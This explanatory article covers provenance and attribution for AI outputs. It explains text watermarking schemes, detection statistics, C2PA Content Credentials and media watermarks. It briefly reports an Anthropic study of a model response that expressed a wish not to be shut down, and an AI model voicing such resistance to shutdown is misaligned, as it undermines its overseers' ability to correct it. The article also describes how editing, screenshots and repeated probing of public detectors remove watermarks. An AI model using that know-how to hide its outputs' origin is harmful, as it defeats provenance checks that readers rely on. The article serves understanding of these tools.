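# Provenance and attribution as transparency requirements for AI-generated outputs

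## Three questions about where an AI output comes from

Provenance and attribution requirements are laws, standards and company policies that call for a checkable account of where an AI-generated text, picture or recording came from. Provenance is the recorded or detectable history of a piece of content: what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. Attribution connects an output to its sources, which may be documents the system looked up while answering or the data developers used to build the model. EU law has required one part of this since 2 August 2026, when AI providers serving the EU market had to start marking generated content so that machines can recognise it.

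Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a city closed its harbour bridge on Tuesday. The chatbot replies in about 150 words that inspectors found cracks in two steel supports and that repairs will take a month. It cites an article from a local newspaper and another from a news agency. An AI-generated picture above the text shows a bridge behind barriers.

We can ask three separate questions about this reply. Did an AI make it? Which documents did the system use to answer? Which training data made the model answer this way? The evidence for each is in a different place. A mark inside the text or picture, or a signed record attached to the picture file, can help show whether an AI made them. The documents are web articles that the system fetched moments before it answered. The training data went into the model months earlier, and the reader usually has no access to it.

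Researchers use "attribution" for both cited documents and training data, which makes the two easy to confuse. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source that supports an answer a corroborative attribution, and a training source that strongly influenced the answer a contributive one. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, trace outputs to a specific model, to training samples and to external documents, and add a fourth origin, the model's internal mechanisms.

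### Who asks, and why

Readers and regulators worry about deception. A reader could mistake the generated picture for a photograph of the actual bridge, and anyone could crop it and repost it as news. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the company's public checking tool as a way to help answer the question "Was this generated with AI?" Readers also want the citations, so they can check whether the story about the cracks is true.

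Authors want credit or payment, depending on how the system used their work. The reporter who interviewed the inspectors would like a link and the visitors it brings. An engineer whose textbook went into the training data will never appear among the links, and wants to know whether the developer used the book and owes anything for it. Authors often cannot find this out. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists the documented training sources of music systems, and 43 of its 105 entries have only a code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. The tutorial also cautions that input records, attribution methods and output audits do not by themselves determine whom a developer should credit or pay.

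Safety researchers want to know what caused an output. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, examines a response in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. It estimates which training texts did most to make that response likely in models of different sizes. For a model with 810 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the top texts shared strings of words with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. A developer who wanted to change the behaviour would have a harder job with the larger model, because a theme is much harder to remove from the data than a phrase.

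### How the chatbot produced its answer

A language model builds a reply one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a piece of one. As a rule of thumb, it is about three-quarters of an English word, so the 150 words about the bridge are roughly 200 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Inspectors found cracks in two steel" it might give "supports" 50 per cent, "beams" 30 per cent, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 20 per cent combined. The program then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same question can get differently worded answers because of this random draw, which is called sampling.

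Sampling also makes it possible to add a watermark, a signal in the content itself that a detector can find but people normally cannot see or hear. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a secret key and the few preceding words in place of the ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can later test whether the sequence of words fits it.

The probabilities come from training. The training program takes a stretch of existing text, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that follows. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This is about 2.3 if the probability was 10 per cent, about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent, and zero if it was 100 per cent. The program then computes the gradient,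 which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text.

Training on a document doesn't leave a labelled entry for it in the model. It shifts a great many of the model's numbers by tiny amounts, and training on other documents shifts the same numbers. Nobody can tell which text was responsible for the words "steel supports" by inspecting the finished model.

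The two cited articles reached the chatbot through retrieval, not training. In retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search, finds documents in an index or on the web, and copies passages from them into the text that the model processes before it writes. This does not change the model's parameters. If the developer finished training the model in spring and the bridge closed in autumn, the newspaper report cannot be among the training data. The training data can include older texts about bridges, steel and inspections, and the model's general knowledge of the subject comes from texts like those.

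### What a detector or a signature can establish

A watermark check is a statistical test with two error-related measures. The detection rate is the share of marked items that the detector finds, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark. At a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages. The bridge answer is 200 tokens long. If news text behaves like psychology text, about one in five such answers would go undetected even without editing.

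The value of a positive result also depends on how common watermarked text is. If half of 1,000 passages of 200 tokens carry the watermark, the detector flags about 400 marked passages and 5 unmarked ones, so nearly every flag is right. If only 10 carry it, the detector flags 8 of those and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

The picture can also carry a different kind of evidence, a digital signature. To make one, a program first computes a cryptographic hash from the file, which is a short string of fixed length. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The issuer then processes the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this file and that no one has altered it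 since. Content Credentials are records signed in this way and attached to files under the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

A signature protects the record from tampering, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, points out that a valid signature does not by itself establish that the recorded history is true or complete. The issuer may have left things out or got them wrong. Uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can also remove the record, so OpenAI's checking tool gives no definite verdict on an image in which it finds no signal. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the tool also does not currently detect content from other companies' models.

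### Counterfactuals

It is a causal question to ask which documents an answer used or which training data shaped it. Researchers make such questions precise by asking what the output would have been without a given document or training example.

The test is easy to run for a retrieved article. An engineer deletes the newspaper report from the model's input and runs the model again. Because sampling changes the wording by chance, the engineer should compare the probability the model gives the original sentence with and without the article. If the probability drops sharply, the model relied on the article. If it barely changes, the article may agree with the answer without being a faithful citation, meaning one to a document the model actually used. The test can still mislead. If the newspaper and the agency both report two cracked supports, deleting either one alone may change nothing, even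 though the answer depends on the pair.

The same test for training data is easy to state. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, express the effect of leaving out one training example *z* as a difference:

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the finished model, θ₋z for the parameters that training would have produced without *z*, and f for the quantity the researcher wants to explain. If f is the loss on the sentence about the cracks, a positive difference means the sentence would have been less likely without *z*, so *z* pushed the model towards it. Measuring this difference directly requires a new training run for every example tested, which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive for large models. Researchers therefore estimate the difference, often with an influence function, a formula for how the output would change if one training example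 had more or less weight.

### Why one answer leaves the others open

With its search function switched off, the same chatbot could write a paragraph about the bridge from its parameters alone. The watermark would be just as detectable, but there would be no documents to cite. The watermark also doesn't establish who wrote the text. Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude, the company's model, wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves, have Claude tidy or translate it, and may end up with an AI signature on it. Purely mechanical corrections would probably leave too few of the model's word choices to detect, but in a translation the model chooses all the words. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects on similar grounds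 to turning invisible watermarks into visible "AI-generated" labels on work that a person and a model made together.

A well-cited answer can also be unmarked. In October 2026, OpenAI announced plans to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU, and Rijo reports that it planned no default change elsewhere. A reader in Lisbon and a reader in Boston could then get the same paragraph with the same two links, but only the Lisbon copy would carry a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other reasons a mark may be missing, including very short passages, heavy paraphrase and text from a model that did not yet support marking. The paragraph would also lack a mark if a journalist had written it.

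The difference between citations and training data is clearest when the answer is wrong. Suppose both articles mention three cracked supports and the chatbot wrote "two". A reader who follows the links can find the mistake in a minute, but the links don't show why the model made it. Worledge and colleagues argue that checking facts against outside sources does little to explain why a model generated them, and so offers little help in correcting the model. An analysis of the training data might turn up old reports about another bridge with two cracked supports. Those reports could plausibly explain the error, but they wouldn't help a reader who wants the right number. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a method for finding candidate source documents, also warns that a high-ranked document is evidence of support and not a definitive causal claim about training or generation.

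The questions overlap in one case, when a model reproduces a training text. Worledge and colleagues suggest treating an output as memorised when a training source both matches it exactly and was highly influential in producing it. Either condition alone is weak evidence of memorisation. "Out of an abundance of caution" appears word for word in many reports of bridge closures, so a match with any one of them is poor evidence that the model took the phrase from that report. A text can also strongly influence an answer without sharing a sentence with it, as the passages about survival instinct did in Anthropic's larger model.

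## Watermarks in generated text

A text watermark replaces the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but a detector that has the key can recompute them.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of a text watermarking scheme. A seed generator turns the watermarking key and the recent tokens into a seed, a value that a program uses to compute random-looking numbers. A sampling rule uses the seed to pick the next token. A scoring function later measures how closely the tokens in a text follow the seeds. Scoring requires only the text and the key, not the user's question or the language model, so it takes little computation and also works on a paragraph copied from the middle of a chat.

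### Aaronson's proposal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out what he believes was the first scheme of this kind in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. He describes it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), starting with the case where the model finds several tokens equally probable. The program gives each candidate a secret score based on the key and the tokens just before it, then writes the candidate with the highest score. The choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can add up the scores over the whole text and see that the total is far too high to be chance.

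Candidates are rarely equally probable, and the general rule has to respect the difference. It is known as Gumbel-max sampling. The program computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate and picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave the token. Take the chatbot's sentence about the bridge, "Inspectors found cracks in two steel", with "supports" at 50 per cent and "beams" at 30 per cent. Suppose the key and context produce 0.60 for "supports" and 0.80 for "beams". Then "supports" gets 0.60² = 0.36 and "beams" gets 0.80^3.33, about 0.48, so the program writes "beams" unless another token does better still. Over many contexts "supports" nevertheless wins exactly 50 per cent of the time and "beams" 30 per cent.

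The detector computes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text this averages 1 per token. In marked text it averages 1.5 for a token with a probability of one half, and about 2.1 for a token with a probability of one quarter. For a token the model was certain of, the average is 1, as in unmarked text, so that token contributes no evidence.

Aaronson proved an upper limit on how many tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence. The limit depends on the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. In a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

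OpenAI could also have stored every output and looked up suspicious texts later. Aaronson thought a lookup service might reveal what other people had been using the model for, and that a match would mean little for text anybody could have produced, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. OpenAI released neither the watermark nor a lookup service. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor that didn't use it.

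### Green lists and the z-score

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to mark text by favouring some words over others. Before each token, a seeded random number generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured green list and a red list. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, the seed depends on the previous token in the default version, and a later variant uses a single green list for the whole text.

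The "hard" form of the scheme forbids red tokens altogether. This makes the watermark easy to detect, in as few as 16 tokens, but it can also rule out the only correct word. The "soft" form adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). This multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. With that value, two equally likely tokens, one green and one red, end up with chances of about 88 and 12 per cent. A red token that had a probability of 99.9 per cent still has at least 99.3 per cent, so the model will almost always choose it.

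The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose the 200-token answer about the bridge contains 128 green tokens, and half the vocabulary is green each time. About 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So z is 28/7.07, about 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the false positive rate at 3 in 100,000 for a threshold of 4. If 1 false positive in 100 is acceptable, the threshold could be about 2.3.

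Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because chance fluctuations shrink relative to the signal. A 50-token passage with the same share of green tokens, 64 per cent, would have 32 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, and z would be only about 2.

Suppose each list depends on the four tokens before it, and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A position keeps its signal only if its own token and all four before it survive, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The surplus of 28 green tokens shrinks to about 7, and z falls to about 1. Even at the looser threshold, the detector would find only about one such passage in twelve. If each list depended on just one earlier token, 56 per cent of positions would keep their signal and z would be about 2.2. A short context survives editing better, but it also recurs more often, and each time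 the program favours the same words. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company's published design.

### Tournament sampling

A green list changes how often the model uses particular words, even on average over all possible lists. Suppose two candidate words have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and δ is again 2. If both have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 98.5 per cent, and if only the other is green, it drops to 55 per cent. Because the drop is much larger than the rise, the likelier word's average probability over all the colourings is about 83 per cent.

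Gumbel-max sampling avoids this, and so can SynthID-Text, the scheme that Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. It picks each token through a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the steps are:

1. The program computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each of the three rounds.
3. The program draws eight candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
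4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. After three rounds one candidate remains, and the program writes it.

A single round shows why the averages stay the same. Suppose "supports" and "beams" each have a probability of one half. If the seed gives "supports" a 1 and "beams" a 0, "supports" wins unless both candidates are "beams", so its chance is 75 per cent. If the scores are reversed, its chance is 25 per cent, and if they are equal, it is 50 per cent. The first two cases are equally likely, so the average is still 50 per cent.

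This works only with two candidates per match. Suppose a match has two copies of "supports" and one of "beams". A fair draw would pick "supports" two times in three, but the tournament picks it only seven times in twelve. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for anyone who wants a stronger watermark and will accept some loss of quality.

To check a text, the detector averages the scores of its tokens over all rounds. Unmarked text averages one half. In the example with one round, marked text would average 0.625. More rounds add evidence, but each uses up some of the randomness, so later rounds add less. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. They found that their scheme was easier to detect than Gumbel-max sampling, and that its distorting version was easier to detect than a soft green list.

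A watermark that leaves word probabilities unchanged on average still changes them under a particular key and context, which makes it detectable. If the same four tokens come up again, the program computes the same seed and favours the same words. Dathathri and colleagues deal with repeats within a response by leaving repeated contexts unmarked. This keeps the probability of any single response the same on average, but several responses to the same prompt can still resemble each other more than they would without a watermark.

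### The marks now in use

Google was the first large company to use such a mark in its products, with SynthID-Text in the Gemini chatbot. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026. It applies the mark worldwide, because it says it has no durable way yet to limit it to one region. Claude models that came out after 2 August had the mark from the start, and Anthropic has since been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's list of supported models looked like this in early December 2026:

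| Claude family | Text watermark | Text watermark, possibly unreliable with non-default sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | none |
| Mythos | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | none |
| Opus | 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 3, 4.5, 4.6 |
| Sonnet | 5, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.6 |
| Haiku | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The sampling settings (temperature, top_p and top_k) affect how much randomness is left for a watermark to use. Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one. Top_p and top_k exclude unlikely tokens.

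OpenAI followed in October 2026 with its own scheme, textGrain, which is on by default only in the EU. In the *China Science Daily* article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Fan Xiaoli (2026) reports an example from Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30 per cent, so the average over all keys stays at 50 per cent. Under any single key the word is still chosen at random, whereas in Gumbel-max sampling the key and the context completely determine it, so the same prompt tends to give the same answer each time.

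The watermark key makes word choice less random, and OpenAI measures this as lost entropy. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. If the key shifts it to 70/30, the entropy falls to about 0.88 bits, a loss of 12 per cent. textGrain limits this share, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains how. At each position, the program sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table with random scores, with one row per block and a fixed number of columns. It then shifts probability towards the blocks with high scores. Each block must keep its original probability when averaged over the columns, and the shift must not remove more than the permitted share of the model's entropy. The program then selects a column at random and draws the token from the adjusted probabilities in that column.

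OpenAI's detection rates for unedited psychology text were about 80 per cent at 200 tokens and 95 per cent at 400, but editing lowers them sharply. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92 per cent to 66 per cent, and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17 per cent. Detection collapses in the green-list example above for a similar reason, since a changed word can spoil the evidence at its own position and at the positions after it.

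According to Rijo, OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but its documents contain no figures for the comparison. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove a less favourable result for very long texts in which editing has removed part of the mark and the model had little choice of words. In their analysis, a text has n tokens, a fraction of about n^(−p) of them still carries the mark, and the model's uncertainty about each next token is about n^(−q). A Gumbel-max mark is then detectable if 2p + q is below 1. A textGrain mark with a fixed number of columns is detectable only if 2p + 2q is below 1, a stricter condition.

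With no editing, p is zero. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a Gumbel-max mark could in principle remain detectable until the chance of choosing any word but the most likely one falls to about 0.01 per cent at each step, and a textGrain mark only until it falls to about 1 per cent. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem describes the limit as texts grow longer. The two researchers also construct a scheme with the same entropy cost that stays detectable where textGrain does not. They conclude that the small fixed table causes the weakness, and that keeping some randomness does not in itself make a mark harder to detect.

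OpenAI promised in October to update its technical report with more details "in the coming weeks", but no updated version seems to be public as of early December. All the detection figures above are OpenAI's own, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector that produced them. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

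### Facts, code and short passages

A watermark can use only the places where the model has more than one plausible next token. In Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica", and "2 + 2 =" by "4". Under all the schemes in use, the model writes the expected token here whatever the key, so that token gives the detector no evidence. The EU's marking rules use 200 tokens as a threshold, but a passage of that length can contain only a few dozen real choices if it is full of names, dates and quotations. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology.

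People disagree about how well code can carry a watermark. Anthropic says code generally carries less of a mark than other text, with more room in the comments than in the instructions. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long et al., 2025) treats programming as a typical hard case. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of choice. A programmer can name a variable in many ways, or write a + b as b + a, and these small choices add up over a long program. Both views can be right, because a new 500-line program has far more room for a mark than a single corrected line.

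Watermarks may be harder to detect in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next token with more certainty, and that training on human feedback can reduce the variation further. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor. It may not carry over to other languages either. Li told Fan that the method works for Chinese in principle, but that OpenAI would have to set the entropy budget and other parameters again because Chinese vocabulary and usage differ so much from English.

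### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement started an argument about whether watermarking harms prose. In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber of Daring Fireball accepts that chatbots already choose words at random. But he argues that this randomness is there to improve the writing, since a model that always picks the most likely word sounds flat. A watermark's randomness has a different purpose, and he thinks it very likely makes the text at least slightly worse. He also objects to Anthropic's suggestion that code has to be exact and prose doesn't, which he says misunderstands prose. The technology news site 404 Media similarly criticizes Anthropic for calling different words "equally good".

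Sean Goedecke, another blogger, replies that a model already chooses words partly at random, so a watermark doesn't replace the best word with a worse one, as critics imagine. If "overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words, a random number decides between them with or without a watermark. A good writer would care which was used, but an unwatermarked chatbot doesn't make that judgement either. Aaronson argues the same about whole texts, since each is one draw from an enormous number of possible answers, nearly all about equally good, and the watermark only affects which one is drawn.

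This reply is convincing for schemes that preserve average probabilities. It fails for green lists, which make unlikely words more common, as in the example where 90 per cent became 83. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suspects that this difference explains part of the quarrel, because Gruber had linked to a demonstration of a green-list scheme.

Tests also suggest that watermarking does not noticeably reduce quality. Google DeepMind compared user ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs up or thumbs down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. OpenAI reports no meaningful loss on benchmarks for its Astra model. But a thumbs-up is a crude measure of style, and Gruber asked for published examples so that readers could judge for themselves. It would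 be fair to give the mathematical argument more weight than the ratings.

The watermark can still reduce variety. Someone who asks for a slogan in ten separate chats wants ten different slogans, but a key that favours the same words each time can make them more alike. The entropy budget in textGrain is meant to limit this effect.

Gruber would object to a watermark even if it didn't harm the prose, because companies apply it without the user seeing it and only they hold the secret needed to check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answers that developers make thousands of decisions about a model that don't serve the individual customer, and that people are angry about this one because they noticed it. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about checking, which depends on who gets access to the detectors. EU rules now cover that access too.

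### How far to trust a positive result

A teacher or editor who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the text really carries the mark. As the counts in the first section showed, this depends on how common marked texts are. Bayes' rule, which combines the test's accuracy with that starting share, gives the probability as

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of texts that carry the mark. Take 80 per cent for d and 1 per cent for f, as in OpenAI's figures for 200-token passages. If a tenth of the texts are marked, the result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), so a positive is about 90 per cent reliable. If one text in a hundred is marked, as in the earlier example, it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099), or about 45 per cent.

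A stricter threshold makes a positive result more reliable but misses more marked text. In the green-list example, a threshold of 4 would miss about half of all marked 200-token answers, but it would flag only 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Even if just one text in a hundred carried the mark, more than 99 per cent of positives would be correct. A teacher who might accuse a student should prefer the stricter threshold. A researcher estimating how much of a website is AI-generated can accept more false positives and correct the total for them.

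False positives also add up when a detector checks many essays or an essay goes through several detectors. A university that runs 10,000 unmarked essays through a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate should expect about 100 to be wrongly flagged. Each company has its own key, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used has to try several detectors. If five independent detectors each have a 1 per cent false positive rate, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked essay is nearly 5 per cent.

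### Removal and forgery

Aaronson said in 2022 that enough effort would defeat his scheme, and he still calls this its central technical drawback. The drawback may be unavoidable. He cites a result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be completely foolproof. Roughly, a detector with few false positives can flag only a small fraction of all good texts, so someone who can keep changing a text without making it worse will eventually reach a version the detector misses. Some researchers are trying to place the signal in the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words. Aaronson expects this to make removal much harder, though there is no theoretical guarantee.

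Gruber and Mowshowitz disagree about whether this ruins watermarks in practice. Gruber expects anyone with something to lose, such as a student, to remove the mark or use a model without one. Mowshowitz expects most people not to bother. He notes that anyone can already revise a text until Pangram, a commercial detector that works from style and needs no key, stops flagging it, and that hardly anybody seems to do so. His main worry is that the few who do remove a mark could present the negative result as proof of innocence. It wouldn't be proof, because detectors often miss marks even in untouched text.

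The opposite risk is forgery, where a text carries a company's mark although the company's model didn't write what the text now says. Keeping the key secret prevents some forgeries. In all the schemes above, the same key makes and checks the mark, so a company that published its key for verification would also let everyone produce marked texts. A detection service lets people check texts without having the key, but they have to trust its operator, who has to limit how they use it.

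Secrecy does not prevent changes made after the text leaves the chatbot. A watermark that survives light editing also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content or combine it with other material. If somebody changed "two" cracked supports to "twenty" in the bridge answer, the watermark would almost certainly remain, but a digital signature over the original text would no longer match.

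## Signed metadata and watermarks for images, audio and video

The generated picture of the bridge can carry both a signed Content Credential in its file and a watermark in its pixels. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer API, and on 31 July it extended SynthID to supported audio. OpenAI uses both because a Content Credential can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. EU marking rules also call for two layers.

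### How a picture gets its credential

Suppose the image model has just finished the picture. The software that attaches the credential then goes through five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One of them lists actions, in this case that an AI model created the image.
2. It computes a hash of the file and stores this as another assertion, the hard binding. The credential sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip at least the bytes that hold the credential.
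3. It gathers the assertions into a claim, which contains a hash of each one. If anybody changes an assertion later, it will no longer match the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key.
5. It adds the company's certificate and, if possible, a timestamp from an independent service.

C2PA (2025) describes 20 standard types of assertion and lets companies define their own, but requires only the list of actions and the hard binding. The certificate is a statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to, say, OpenAI. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right website, but C2PA keeps its own trust list of authorities. A validator, the program that checks credentials, recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list.

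If a newspaper crops the picture, its hash changes and the old binding fails. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore writes a new credential for the cropped version and keeps the old one inside it as an ingredient. C2PA distinguishes parent ingredients, such as the uncropped picture, from components, such as one clip in a longer video, and inputs, such as the user's prompt. A reader can follow these back to the original. If somebody edits the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the history has a gap. A later signer can still add a new credential, but the reader has to rely on that signer for whatever happened in between.

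### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows who signed the statements and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since, but C2PA says explicitly that it does not show whether the statements are true. According to C2PA, the signer can be a person, a device or an online service, and can use a pseudonym or stay anonymous.

Readers can usually trust the statement that the picture was generated, because OpenAI has little reason to claim falsely that its own model made an image. Photographs are harder to verify. A camera pointed at a screen showing the generated picture of the bridge would correctly record that it took a photograph. A genuine photograph of a different bridge, with the wrong caption, would also pass every check.

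*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, concludes that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. It also concludes that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance, and recommends that camera makers do the signing in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing environment was, but nobody has settled how validators should explain this to the public.

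### Watermarks in pixels and sound

SynthID-Image marks a picture after the model has finished it, whereas a text watermark influences the model's choice of words as it writes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that adds the watermark and a decoder that checks for it. This arrangement works with any image model, which is one reason other companies can adopt it. For audio, SynthID puts the watermark in the recording's frequency components.

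A picture has far more room for a mark than a paragraph does. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of more than three million numbers, and the encoder can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. The 200-token answer about the bridge offers at most 200 choices. The extra room lets the encoder hide a payload, a short message such as an identifier. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between payload, picture quality and robustness. A longer message needs a stronger pattern, or it breaks more easily when somebody compresses the file.

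Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, hides 256 bits in each picture. In an unmarked picture, the decoder should get about 128 of them right by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a mark as present if at least 192 bits, or three-quarters, are right. That threshold is 8 standard deviations above chance, compared with the 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for text. If the decoded bits behaved like coin tosses, fewer than one unmarked picture in a thousand trillion would reach it. Bits decoded from real photographs may not behave that way, so developers still have to measure the false positive rate.

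Google's researchers did this for SynthID-O, the version of its image watermark that Google offers to partners. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports a detection rate of 99.72 per cent under worst-case changes to the picture, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The next best method reached 83.37 per cent. These are Google's own results, but they are far better than OpenAI's for short text passages, and the false positive rate is a tenth as high.

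Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or audio file. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that support for Apple is coming. For video and audio, the detector identifies the segments that carry a mark, which helps when somebody has inserted a generated clip into real footage.

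Google says people make a million verification requests a day through its products. If half the files checked were unmarked and the detectors had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they would wrongly flag about 500 files a day. Google may well use a stricter threshold for its public detectors, but it says only that false alarms are very rare.

Some everyday changes defeat media watermarks. The European Broadcasting Union tried out the main detectors in summer 2026 and found that Google's failed to recognise a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image (EBU, 2026). In July, a Reuters test found that Meta's detector for its own watermark missed some Meta-generated images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that determined attackers can use generative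 AI to remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks.

Opening a detector to everyone also lets attackers test each altered version of a picture against it. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes a detector public. Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, which slows this trial and error.

Nvidia also offers a detector that needs no watermark. It uses statistical traces common in AI-generated video to estimate the probability that each frame, and the clip as a whole, is synthetic. In principle it can detect video from any model, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks and point out that recognising a picture as synthetic does not establish where it came from.

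### Recovering a lost credential

A picture can lose its signed credential when a website recompresses it. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository and have the encoder hide an identifier in the picture's pixels. If a validator finds no credential in the file, it reads the identifier and uses it to retrieve the copy from the repository. The repository doesn't need to store the picture.

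The file's hash will no longer match the recovered record, because the website changed the bytes. The record's signature is still valid, but the link between the record and the picture now depends on the watermark. Young and colleagues consider this combination strong enough for high-confidence validation if the software created and signed the original record in a secure environment. OpenAI's announcement describes the two layers as separate signals and does not mention using the watermark to find the record.

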